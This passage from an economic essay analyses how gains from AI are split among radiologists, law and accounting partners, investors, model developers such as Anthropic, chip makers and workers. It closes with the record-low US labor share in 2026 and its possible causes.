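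Liability protects radiologists as well. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed can sue the radiologist who signed the report, but if no radiologist looked at the scan, the hospital or the AI seller bears that risk. Suppose AI reads a scan for $5 instead of $60, but its errors lead to one extra $1 million settlement for every 20,000 scans. The settlements add $50 a scan, so only $5 of the $55 saving remains. If AI made fewer costly errors than radiologists, liability would give hospitals a reason to use it.

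### What happens to a legal bill when AI halves the hours

No payer like Medicare sets law firms' fees, so who gains from a saving from AI depends on how the firms charge. Most large American firms are partnerships, owned by partners who share what is left after paying salaried lawyers, called associates, and other costs. Firms usually bill clients by the hour, and much of the partners' profit comes from charging more for an associate's hour than it costs the firm.

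Suppose a matter takes a partner 20 hours at $1,000 an hour and an associate 80 hours at $500. The client pays $60,000. The associate costs the firm $150 an hour, or $12,000, which leaves the partners $48,000, ignoring other costs. An AI tool that costs $1,000 then halves both lawyers' hours. The table assumes that the firm eventually pays for fewer associate hours.

| Case | Client pays | Associate gets | AI seller gets | Partners get | Partners' profit per hour of partner time |
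|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $12,000 | 0 | $48,000 | $2,400 |
| Hourly billing, same rates | $30,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $23,000 | $2,300 |
| Fixed fee, unchanged | $60,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $53,000 | $5,300 |
| Fixed fee, reduced by competition | $45,000 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $38,000 | $3,800 |

Under hourly billing the client saves $30,000, of which $25,000 comes out of the partners' profit. The partners would have to raise their hourly rates by 83 percent to recover that profit on this matter. They therefore have a reason to avoid AI, or to switch to fixed fees if clients will accept them.

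Partners may not lose much even under hourly billing, because they still earn almost as much per hour of their own time (last column). If they can fill the ten hours they save with a second matter of the same kind, they make $46,000 in total, the associate is back to 80 hours, and the two clients together pay what one used to pay. The partners' income then depends on how much more legal work clients want when it gets cheaper.

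If the fixed fee stays the same, the client gains nothing. The partners gain $5,000 and get half of their time back, while the associate loses $6,000 in pay. If she can work elsewhere for $80 an hour, her rent is only $70 an hour, and losing 40 hours costs her $2,800 in rent.

Associates earn an annual salary, so firms are likely to respond first by hiring fewer of them. That would also weaken Garicano and Rayo's training bargain.

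Large law firms were earning substantial rents when AI tools arrived. Average profits per equity partner at the 100 highest-earning American firms were a little over $3 million in 2024, according to the trade magazine The American Lawyer. Leading firms had been paying first-year associates $225,000 since late 2023, and by 2025 some of their senior partners charged more than $2,000 an hour. The National Association for Law Placement found that a record share of 2024's law graduates, more than 93 percent, had a job about ten months after graduating.

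These figures predate AI agents that can do long pieces of legal work, so they are a baseline for measuring AI's effect. They also make it unlikely that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 greatly reduced the incomes of partners or associates at the top firms. The Dallas Fed found that AI exposure is associated with faster wage growth where experience is highly paid, as it is in law, which suggests that partners are safer than associates.

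### How investors get around the ban on owning law firms

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4 bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with people who aren't lawyers or letting them own part of a law firm. The association can't enforce the rule, but almost every state has adopted some version of it. The rule doesn't restrict how a firm's owners do the work, so partners can replace associates with AI and keep the profit, but a private equity fund can't buy the firm to do the same.

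Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms at the start of 2021. Firms there can have outside owners if they get a state licence and appoint a lawyer to oversee compliance. In 2025 the accounting firm KPMG received a licence to open a law firm in the state. An Arizona licence doesn't let a firm practise in every state, so investors who want a national law firm still face other states' rules.

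Investors have therefore turned to management companies. The lawyers keep the law firm but sell its support business, including the offices, software, marketing and administrative staff, to a company that investors can own. The law firm then pays that company for its services, but generally can't pay it a share of legal fees. Investors have long used the same structure for medical practices in states where ordinary companies may not employ doctors to practice medicine.

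The size of that charge determines who gains from AI. Suppose a law firm takes in $100 million a year and spends $40 million on associates and $30 million on support, leaving the partners $30 million. They sell the support business to investors for $50 million and agree to pay $38 million a year for the same services. The partners now earn $22 million a year, and the investors earn $8 million.

If AI cuts the cost of support by $8 million and the charge stays the same, the investors' profit doubles. If AI instead cuts spending on associates by $8 million, the partners get the money, at least until the investors negotiate a higher charge.

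The sale also moves income between generations of lawyers. The current partners share $50 million at once, more than six years' worth of the income they give up. An associate who becomes a partner later gets a share of the lower profits but none of the sale price. In this example, investors pay today's professionals for a rent that would have gone to future professionals.

### Accounting firms that investors already own

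Outside investors can buy into accounting because ownership rules cover only part of the profession. American states generally require licensed accountants to own most of any firm that signs audits, but have no such rule for tax work, bookkeeping or consulting. A private equity fund can therefore split a firm in two, leaving the audit practice to the accountants and buying a large stake in the rest.

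The private equity fund TowerBrook bought into the accounting firm EisnerAmper in 2021. New Mountain Capital bought a majority of Grant Thornton's American non-audit business in 2024, and Blackstone bought into Citrin Cooperman in 2025. The reasons for these deals included partners' wish to retire and the chance to merge many small firms. The deals show that investors expect to profit from accounting, but not that they expect the profits to come from AI.

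In 2025 Crete Professionals Alliance, a group of accounting firms backed by the investment company Thrive, announced that it would spend $500 million buying more firms and equip them with AI tools. Later that year OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, the part of Thrive that buys such businesses. A model developer with such a stake can profit from an accountant's work both by selling the AI and by owning part of the business that employs her.

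Small firms appeal to buyers because using AI to cut staff costs can raise a firm's value. Suppose a buyer pays $6 million for a firm that makes a profit of $1 million a year, or six times its profit. If AI then cuts annual staff costs by $500,000 and fees don't change, the profit rises to $1.5 million and the firm is worth $9 million at the same multiple, so the buyer gains $3 million.

But if several buyers expect the same saving, they will bid up the price, and the retiring partners will get much of the gain. If competing firms use the same AI and cut their fees, clients will get it instead. Either way, the staff lose unless the firm finds them other work.

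The measured results so far concern productivity. Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, of Stanford and MIT, found in 2025 that accountants who used generative AI finished clients' monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner and supported 55 percent more clients a week. Part of that difference may be because more capable accountants started using AI first. The comparison also doesn't show what happened to fees, salaries or profits, so it can't confirm that buyers will earn as much as they hope.

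### Whether the rules protect the public or the professionals

Professional bodies defend these restrictions on safety grounds. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America once wrote to the FDA urging it to hold off on AI that works without a doctor, because it couldn't yet take account of a patient's circumstances or notice unexpected findings (AuntMinnie, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). More recently, the ACR asked the FDA to define which "qualified end user" may operate AI tools, so that someone competent can catch their mistakes. AuntMinnie's opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* argues that taking the radiologist out moves the risk to patients.

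The Swedish trial gives them some support, since a radiologist was still involved in every reading. It is good evidence for dropping most second readings, but it didn't test doing without a radiologist altogether. It also weakens any claim that more radiologists always means better care, because AI with fewer readings found more cancers.

Critics reply that the same bodies represent people whose income depends on the rules. If AI alone could read a scan as safely as a radiologist, a law requiring her signature would add her $60 fee to every scan without helping the patient. Patients can't easily judge whether the law is necessary, and the people best able to judge are often radiologists.

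Lawyers have a different argument for restricting ownership. An investor who wants a quick return might press a lawyer to settle a case early when the client would do better by waiting. That risk is real, but partners who bill by the hour also have a conflict of interest with their clients, because they earn more when a case takes longer. The argument for the ban depends on whether outside owners would make such conflicts worse, and on whether a licensing system like Arizona's can control them.

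Relaxing the two kinds of rule would also affect rents differently. If a state let software companies give legal advice without a lawyer, they could undercut law firms, and clients would pay less. If it only let investors buy law firms, the same number of lawyers would compete for clients. Investors might fund better AI, and competition might then lower fees, but the investors could also simply collect profits that used to go to partners.

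## Who earns the revenue from AI

A law firm that replaces an associate's hours with AI pays part of the saving to a software company. The software company pays a model developer, which pays a data-center owner for the use of computers, and the data-center owner has already paid a chip maker. So far, chip makers and data-center owners have earned most of the profit. Model developers have fast-growing revenue but small profits or large losses. Their shareholders have become rich mainly because investors expect much bigger profits later.

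### Revenue and computing costs at Anthropic

Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, twelve times the figure a year earlier. The table combines her figures with those in *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research company Sacra. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The first-quarter cost and loss were calculated by subtracting the later quarters from totals for longer periods.

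| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice. Such short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than the same computing under multi-year contracts, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

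Anthropic didn't disclose the price difference. If long contracts were a third cheaper, the same computers would have cost about $1.7 billion less, turning the operating loss into a profit of $1.1 billion. The difference went to whoever had spare computers that quarter, and it is the temporary shortage rent that *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* predicts for chip owners.

OpenAI's losses were much larger. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid one supplier more than it earned from all its customers. These figures come from press reports, not a public filing.

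Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't directly comparable. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys $1 of AI through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost, while OpenAI counts only the 20 cents or so that it receives. About 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the accounting method makes a big difference to its reported revenue.

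Some analysts think the underlying business is far more profitable than it appears from these results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centers, estimates Anthropic's gross margin on answering customers' requests at 85 percent, as 许 reports in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*. At that margin, answering requests would cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, while the company's whole computing bill was 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Most of the difference presumably pays for research and training new models.

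The 85 percent margin is a good guide to profit only if a model keeps selling for a long time. A drug company can spend a billion dollars on research and then sell the same pill for a decade. But SemiAnalysis estimates that about 80 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. A developer that has to replace its product every few months can't treat training as a one-time expense, so the lower margins are a better guide to its profit.

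### How shareholders gained while the company lost money

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, about three times its revenue. Sacra attributes $94.3 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares, and similar instruments. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost to the company, so most of the reported loss was a gain for the noteholders.

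Anthropic's operations, however, brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used over the same nine months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

On November 19, Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Estimates of the company's total value vary. Bhuiyan (2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*) gives $1.3 trillion at the closing price. Constantin gives more than $2 trillion at the opening price, which would imply at least $1.7 trillion at the close. The two estimates probably count different numbers of shares.

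Even at the lower valuation, the first day's rise from $83 to $97 added nearly $190 billion in market value, more than five times Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year. The gain reflects investors' expectations of future profits, not money that customers paid or that lawyers and programmers lost that day. It becomes income from AI only if those profits materialize.

When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) estimated that the company would need annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, with a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent, to justify that price. Early investors can profit before it is clear whether AI companies will earn that much. The University of Michigan turned a $20 million stake in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

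### Where $100 of spending goes

Suppose a law firm pays $100 for contract-review software built on Claude, and the software company keeps $50 and pays Anthropic the other $50. At its third-quarter ratios of costs to revenue, Anthropic spends $29 on computing and $23 on everything else to earn that $50, so it loses about $2.

The $29 goes to the owner of a data center, whose profit can be estimated from older figures. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.4 billion on revenue of $33.0 billion, a margin of 35 percent, and Google's cloud business had a margin of about 24 percent. At a margin of 30 percent, the owner would make about $9 in profit and have $20 in costs. If a fifth of those costs are for electricity, staff and other running expenses, the remaining $16 pays for the building and equipment.

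*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80 percent of a data center's cost, or $13 of the $16. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, earned an operating profit of $36.0 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025. Its gross margin, before research and administrative costs, was 73 percent. The table uses Nvidia's operating margin of 63 percent for all of the gear.

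| Recipient | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software company, for its own costs and profit | $50 | Assumption |
| Anthropic, for everything except computing | $21 | Reported ratios; it spends $23 |
| Data-center owner, profit | $9 | Estimate from cloud companies' 2025 margins |
| Data-center owner, running costs | $4 | Assumption |
| Builders of the data center | $3 | Estimate |
| Chip and equipment makers, profit | $8 | Estimate from Nvidia's 2025 margin, probably too high |
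| Chip and equipment makers, costs | $5 | Estimate |
| Total | $100 | |

The estimate of the equipment makers' profit is probably too high, because cables and cooling systems are less profitable than Nvidia's chips. Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, so these cloud companies keep some of that profit. They also get a commission when they sell Claude on their own marketplaces, and the table counts that commission among Anthropic's costs.

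Even with generous allowances for these errors, the companies that supply the computing profit from this sale and the model developer doesn't. Under Anthropic's preferred measure, which leaves out share-based pay and charitable charges, it would earn $7.50 on its $50 instead of losing $2, still less than half the $17 that the chip makers and the data-center owner earn together.

These companies also own parts of one another. Google invests in Anthropic and is also one of its major suppliers, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud. Anthropic also pays SpaceX, which develops models that compete with Claude, $1.25 billion a month to use its supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE. A company can therefore profit from Claude's growth even if it loses customers to Claude.

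### How much of the profit is rent

For an owner of capital, a rent is a return above the cost of capital, which is the return investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk, so the profit in the table isn't all rent.

The data-center owner spends $16 a year on equipment and buildings for this customer. If these last five years, the owner had to invest about $80 at the start, and on average $40 of that is still tied up. At a 10 percent cost of capital, investors need $4 a year, so about $5 of the $9 profit is rent. If the chips become obsolete after three years instead of five, the annual cost rises from $16 to $27, and the owner makes no profit.

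Nvidia needs relatively little capital for each dollar of profit because other companies manufacture its chips. Most of its margin is therefore rent, although part of the margin is a return on years of research that could have failed.

Whether Anthropic earned a rent depends on how profit is measured. Its adjusted profit, which excludes share-based pay and donations, was roughly $4 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a very high return on the roughly $10 billion of investors' money it had used up. But share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders. Counting both items, the company had an operating loss of $1.3 billion and so earned no rent.

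### Why model developers might keep high profits

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand firms use it or a million. Suppose two developers each spend $10 billion a year on training and 15 cents to serve each dollar of sales. The developer with $40 billion in sales has $24 billion left after both costs, while the one with $10 billion in sales loses $1.5 billion. The smaller company can't match the larger one's spending for long unless investors cover its losses.

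Doug O'Laughlin, the president of SemiAnalysis, compares AI to the chip industry, where the second-place company usually has a smaller market share and worse margins. His firm's analysts expect the developer with the best model to charge a premium and OpenAI to have to compete on price.

The shortage of computing capacity also protects developers that reserved it early from new competitors. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. A newcomer would have to pay the high short-term prices that hurt Anthropic in the third quarter.

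The same contracts could ruin a developer if demand is lower than expected. Tully reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts described in its first public filing. Williams argues in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to cover the commitments. SemiAnalysis is less worried, partly because some of the agreements bind Anthropic for only 90 days. Under either view, profit from the contracts is uncertain because reserved computers earn a rent only if computing stays scarce.

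Customers may find it hard to leave an AI developer. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says that Anthropic has to become so embedded in its clients' operations that switching is costly. PitchBook argues that a lead on benchmarks fades in six to twelve months but switching costs last. Developers also learn from their users' data, though contracts with businesses often limit how developers can use it.

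Anthropic's established customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. This is weak evidence of lock-in, because customers can also greatly increase their spending on a product they could easily stop using.

AI that speeds up AI research could matter more than any of these advantages. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If better models help their developer build the next ones, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading. The developer could then charge high prices for years.

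### Why competition might pass the gains to users

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years, so developers cannot keep charging the original price for the same quality.

Anthropic already had to give up about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters because of price cuts on new models and contractual discounts. That was more than 3 percent of what it would otherwise have earned in the third quarter.

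Customers also have alternatives of similar quality. Sacra reports that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new models come out. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. If he is right, many customers weren't locked in.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best closed ones. The leading ones come from Chinese companies, and American firms rent them out from servers in the United States. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on one of them instead of relying entirely on Claude. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, who runs the kitchen-appliance company Mill, as saying some open models "are as good without the price tag".

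Software companies have some bargaining power over the developers that supply their AI models because they can switch to another supplier. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. But Anthropic also has an alternative to supplying Spellbook, since it can now sell directly to Spellbook's customers.

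AI prices can fall while margins stay high because many customers keep moving to the newest model. Anthropic charges developers $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) written by Sonnet 5.5, $20 for Opus 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The price gap is partly a scarcity rent on abilities that only a few models have, and it lasts until cheaper models catch up. An AI company can earn such rents for years, but only if it keeps spending on new models.

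Competition among developers doesn't protect professionals. In the bargaining formula, a cheaper model gives the employer a better alternative to the worker, which lowers her pay. With competition, the money goes to her employer or its clients instead of Anthropic.

Developers' revenue is also still small next to professional pay. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026. That is about 1 percent of what the top fifth of American households earn from work, and some of it comes from customers in other countries. Even if all of it had come out of professionals' pay, most of them would hardly have noticed. SemiAnalysis notes that Anthropic's Fortune 500 customers spend, on average, less than 0.1 percent of their budgets with the company.

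### Staff who own shares

Some of the largest gains from AI have gone to skilled professionals at the companies that develop it. OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. Few people can train leading models, and rival companies compete to hire them, so much of this pay is a scarcity rent.

Anthropic's share-based pay was probably about $1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, judging by the gap between its adjusted and operating results, minus the donation charge. In February, the company had let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares. Staff could sell another 10 percent of their holdings on the first day of trading in November (Dina 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*).

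Official statistics can leave out much of what employees gain from being paid in shares. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $1 million as pay and keeps them while they triple in value. The first $1 million counts as labor income. The other $2 million is a capital gain, which the national accounts exclude from income. Most of the $3 million depended on her owning the shares, though she may think of it all as the reward for her job.

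Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. If they do, charities will receive most of the founders' gains. The founders could still keep control, because they jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters and no right to profits (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

### Owners who lose

AI can also make capital less valuable. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and software, lost about 16 percent of its market value on February 3, 2026, after Anthropic released a set of legal tools. An index of Indian technology companies, many of which do outsourced programming, fell about 6 percent the next day. Investors expected AI to do some of the work that these companies sell.

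These falls in share prices also reflect forecasts, and the prices can recover. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, has already lost much of its business. In October 2025 it cut 45 percent of its staff and blamed AI and a loss of visitors from Google. Its owners and workers both lost, while students got answers from cheap or free chatbots. A loss like this moves income between companies and their customers, so it wouldn't be evidence of a shift from labor to capital even if a chatbot's owner profited.

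### Whether firms that use AI earn higher profits

The earliest evidence came from share prices. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang scored American public companies by their employees' exposure to generative AI. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies earned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in the least exposed, which adds up to roughly 4 percentage points over ten trading days.

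One study of the first weeks after ChatGPT's release suggests that investors expected companies with many employees exposed to AI to benefit, for example by saving on wages. The results varied widely between and within industries. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because it measured expectations before any of these companies could have earned much from ChatGPT.

Surveys of actual results have been less encouraging. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 39 percent of respondents said AI had affected their organization's operating profit, and most of those put the effect at less than 5 percent. In the Danish central bank's research, about half of the firms using AI hadn't yet found it profitable. Both surveys rely on managers' judgments, and McKinsey's predates the AI agents of 2026.

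Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) found in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* that American companies that invested more in older kinds of AI during the 2010s grew faster in sales, employment and market value. The growth came mainly from new products rather than from replacing workers. A link between AI and profit would be hard to interpret, however, because successful companies can afford more AI, so higher profits may lead to AI investment rather than result from it.

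A firm's advantage from AI also tends to shrink as other firms adopt the technology. Suppose one accounting firm cuts the cost of a tax return from $400 to $300 and still charges $500. Its profit rises from $100 to $200 a return. Once competitors have the same software, they can charge $400 and earn what they used to, saving the client $100. Owners' long-run gains will therefore be smaller than early adopters' profits, unless something other than cost keeps competitors out.

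### What consumers gain

People can benefit from AI without paying for it, and neither company accounts nor wage data include that benefit. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, tried to measure it by asking Americans how much they would need to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Multiplying that by 12 months and about 82 million users gives a gain of roughly $97 billion a year, several times OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2025.

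The estimate is rough because people struggle to put a price on something they get free. It may also include some of the rent that freelancers lost when clients switched to chatbots.

A large gain for users would fit the history of other technologies. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 percent of the total value of their inventions between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. AI developers could keep more if their lead over rivals lasts, and even 2 percent of a very large gain would make them rich.

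## The record-low American labor share of 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American businesses outside farming paid workers 52.7 percent of the value they produced, the lowest labor share since records began in 1947, according to the December issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A shift of income from professionals to owners would lower this number, but so would many other changes. Most of the fall came before ChatGPT existed, and the drop in the year to mid-2026 came more from rising prices than from rising productivity.

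### How the bureau calculates the share

The bureau divides workers' total compensation, including benefits and employers' payroll taxes, by the value businesses add to what they buy from one another. It leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and households. The remaining businesses produced about 76 percent of American GDP in 2025.

Self-employed people complicate this calculation because their income is partly pay for their work and partly a return on their business. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same hourly pay as employees in the same sector and counts anything above that as capital income. Suppose a partner in a law firm works 2,000 hours a year and makes $1 million, while employees in the sector average $50 an hour. The bureau would count $100,000 of her income as pay and $900,000 as capital income. If she replaced associates with AI and made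 another $200,000, all of it would also count as capital income.

The Commerce Department's data give an even lower number. Employees received 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to IBTimes' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which they get less than half. Gross domestic income covers the whole economy. It includes government, where most measured output is pay, but also the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, which involves almost no labor. Employee compensation also leaves out everything the self-employed earn. The two percentages therefore can't be compared, though both are at record lows.

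### The fall since 1960

The bureau's labor share peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960, according to data charted in Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It was still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). The average for the 2020s comes from Al-Eqtisadiah's *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* (2026).

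| Period | Labor share | Fall since previous row, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 | 66.2% | |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% | 2.3 |
| Average for the 2020s | 55.6% | 8.3 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% | 1.9 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% | 0.9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 0.1 |

Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent. At least half of the 13.5-point fall since 1960 therefore happened between 2000 and 2010, long before chatbots could do professional work such as drafting contracts.

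These figures come from different releases, and the bureau keeps revising them. Its first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1 percent (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). The bureau then lowered it to 53.7 percent, and Al-Eqtisadiah later reported 53.6 percent. The estimate for the second quarter was 52.9 percent at first and 52.8 percent a month later.

The 0.1-point fall in the last row is probably too small. In the December release, labor cost per unit of output fell by about 0.5 percent during the third quarter. Even with flat prices, that would lower the labor share by about a quarter of a point. The bureau has therefore probably raised its second-quarter figure to 53 percent or more since September.

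### Explanations for the long decline

Economists were debating the falling labor share years before generative AI. Karabarbounis and Neiman found in 2014 that it had fallen in most countries and industries. They attributed about half of the fall since the 1980s to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, as Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025) explain in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*. If machines get cheaper and can easily replace workers, firms spend a larger part of their budget on machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo's work on automation describes the same process task by task.

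A different explanation is the growth of very large companies. Suppose one firm pays 70 percent of its output to workers and a more efficient rival pays 40 percent. If each produces half of total output, the average labor share is 55 percent. If the efficient firm grows to 70 percent of total output, the average falls to 49 percent, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays to workers. Large firms may also use their market power to charge higher prices, and the extra revenue goes to profit.

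Globalization can lower the labor share if companies move their most labor-intensive work abroad and keep the rest at home. Weaker unions can lower it by reducing the share of rents that workers can bargain for, and Stansbury and Summers favor this explanation for the loss of worker rents. These causes overlap, since a union has less power if the employer can credibly threaten to move the factory, so the decline can't be cleanly divided among them.

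Part of the decline may not be real. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin argued in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (2013) that about a third of it came from the way the bureau estimates self-employed people's pay. If self-employed people's hourly earnings grow faster than employees', as law partners' might, the method increasingly understates their labor income. In 2020, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng attributed the whole decline to the decision to count software and research as investment, which raised measured output and assigned the increase to capital.

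Returns on capital can help distinguish between these explanations. If firms had simply bought more cheap machines, the return on each dollar invested should have fallen, or at least not risen. But Phillips quotes JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who found that nonfinancial companies' return on capital is high by historical standards and rose around the pandemic. That fits market power or workers' weaker bargaining power better than cheap machines. It also suggests that whatever raised owners' returns in the 2020s started before generative AI was widely used.

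### Whether AI caused the latest drop

The labor share depends on three quantities:

labor share = hourly pay / (output per hour × price of output)

If AI let workers produce more and employers kept the gain, output per hour would rise faster than inflation-adjusted pay. The table compares two recent years, using the bureau's August figures for all businesses, including farms. The entries are percentage changes over the year to the second quarter, and the last row is calculated from the bureau's indexes.

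| | Year to mid-2025 | Year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Output per hour | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Labor cost per unit of output | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Price of output | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| Labor share | about 0 | −3.2 |

Productivity grew equally fast in both years, but the labor share fell only in the second, by 3.2 percent, or about 1.7 percentage points. The main difference was that prices rose faster in the second year. If they had risen by 2 percent, as in the first year, the share would have fallen by only about 0.6 percent. Morgan Stanley also found that most of the profit growth in the second quarter came from higher prices.

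Oil is one likely reason for the rise in prices. The United States produces a lot of it, and when the price goes up, oil companies' output is worth more while their staff do the same work for the same pay. AI may have contributed by making chips and computing scarce, but that would explain only a small part of a price increase across the whole economy.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also doubts that AI is responsible so far. In Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026), he attributes recent productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and slower hiring by firms that had overhired after the pandemic. He wrote that "productivity growth protects margins, not income". He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated profits in fewer firms, and that the labor share could fall below 50 percent if that continues.

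Indeed Hiring Lab likewise links part of the productivity growth to the hiring surge of 2022. Output per hour dropped when firms hired so many people, and it has since recovered. Since late 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, faster than the 1.5 percent of the previous business cycle but barely above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

The case for AI is stronger in the third-quarter data, which came out after Daco gave his view. Output outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent with no increase in hours worked. At nonfinancial corporations, output per hour was 5.0 percent higher than a year earlier, labor cost per unit of output was 0.8 percent lower, and profit per unit was 18.7 percent higher. One would expect these results if AI let companies grow without hiring and owners kept most of the gain. Total corporate profits rose by $206 billion at an annual rate,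 after a rise of $384 billion in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

One quarter of strong productivity growth is limited evidence. The bureau first estimated the growth at 3.6 percent and raised the estimate to 4.9 percent a month later, so it could easily change again. The national figures also don't show which companies used AI.

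Spending on AI could lower the labor share even if AI had replaced no workers. Nvidia's operating profit was running at about $144 billion a year in late 2025. If all of that counted as American output, the labor share would be about 0.3 percentage points higher without it. Some of the profit probably belongs in other countries' accounts, so 0.3 is an upper estimate. That is still a sizable effect for one company, and very little of the profit can be money that lawyers or programmers used to earn.

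Data centers have a similar effect because the bureau doesn't subtract depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages. Suppose a data center adds $100 of value, of which $10 pays its staff, $70 covers the chips' loss of value and $20 is profit. The labor share is 10 percent, but it would be a third if the bureau subtracted the $70, which only replaces old chips. As data centers become a bigger part of the economy, the official labor share falls by more than owners gain.

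AI affects the labor share mostly after the servers start working. Buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP, because the import cancels out the investment. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers reached $450 billion a year in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. Much of AI's effect may therefore still be ahead.

### How much lower pay could explain

Apollo estimates that AI costs workers $28 billion a year in lost pay, which is about 0.11 percentage points of the labor share in nonfarm businesses. GDP is about $33 trillion, and these businesses produce 76 percent of it, or roughly $25.1 trillion, so one percentage point of their labor share is worth about $251 billion a year.

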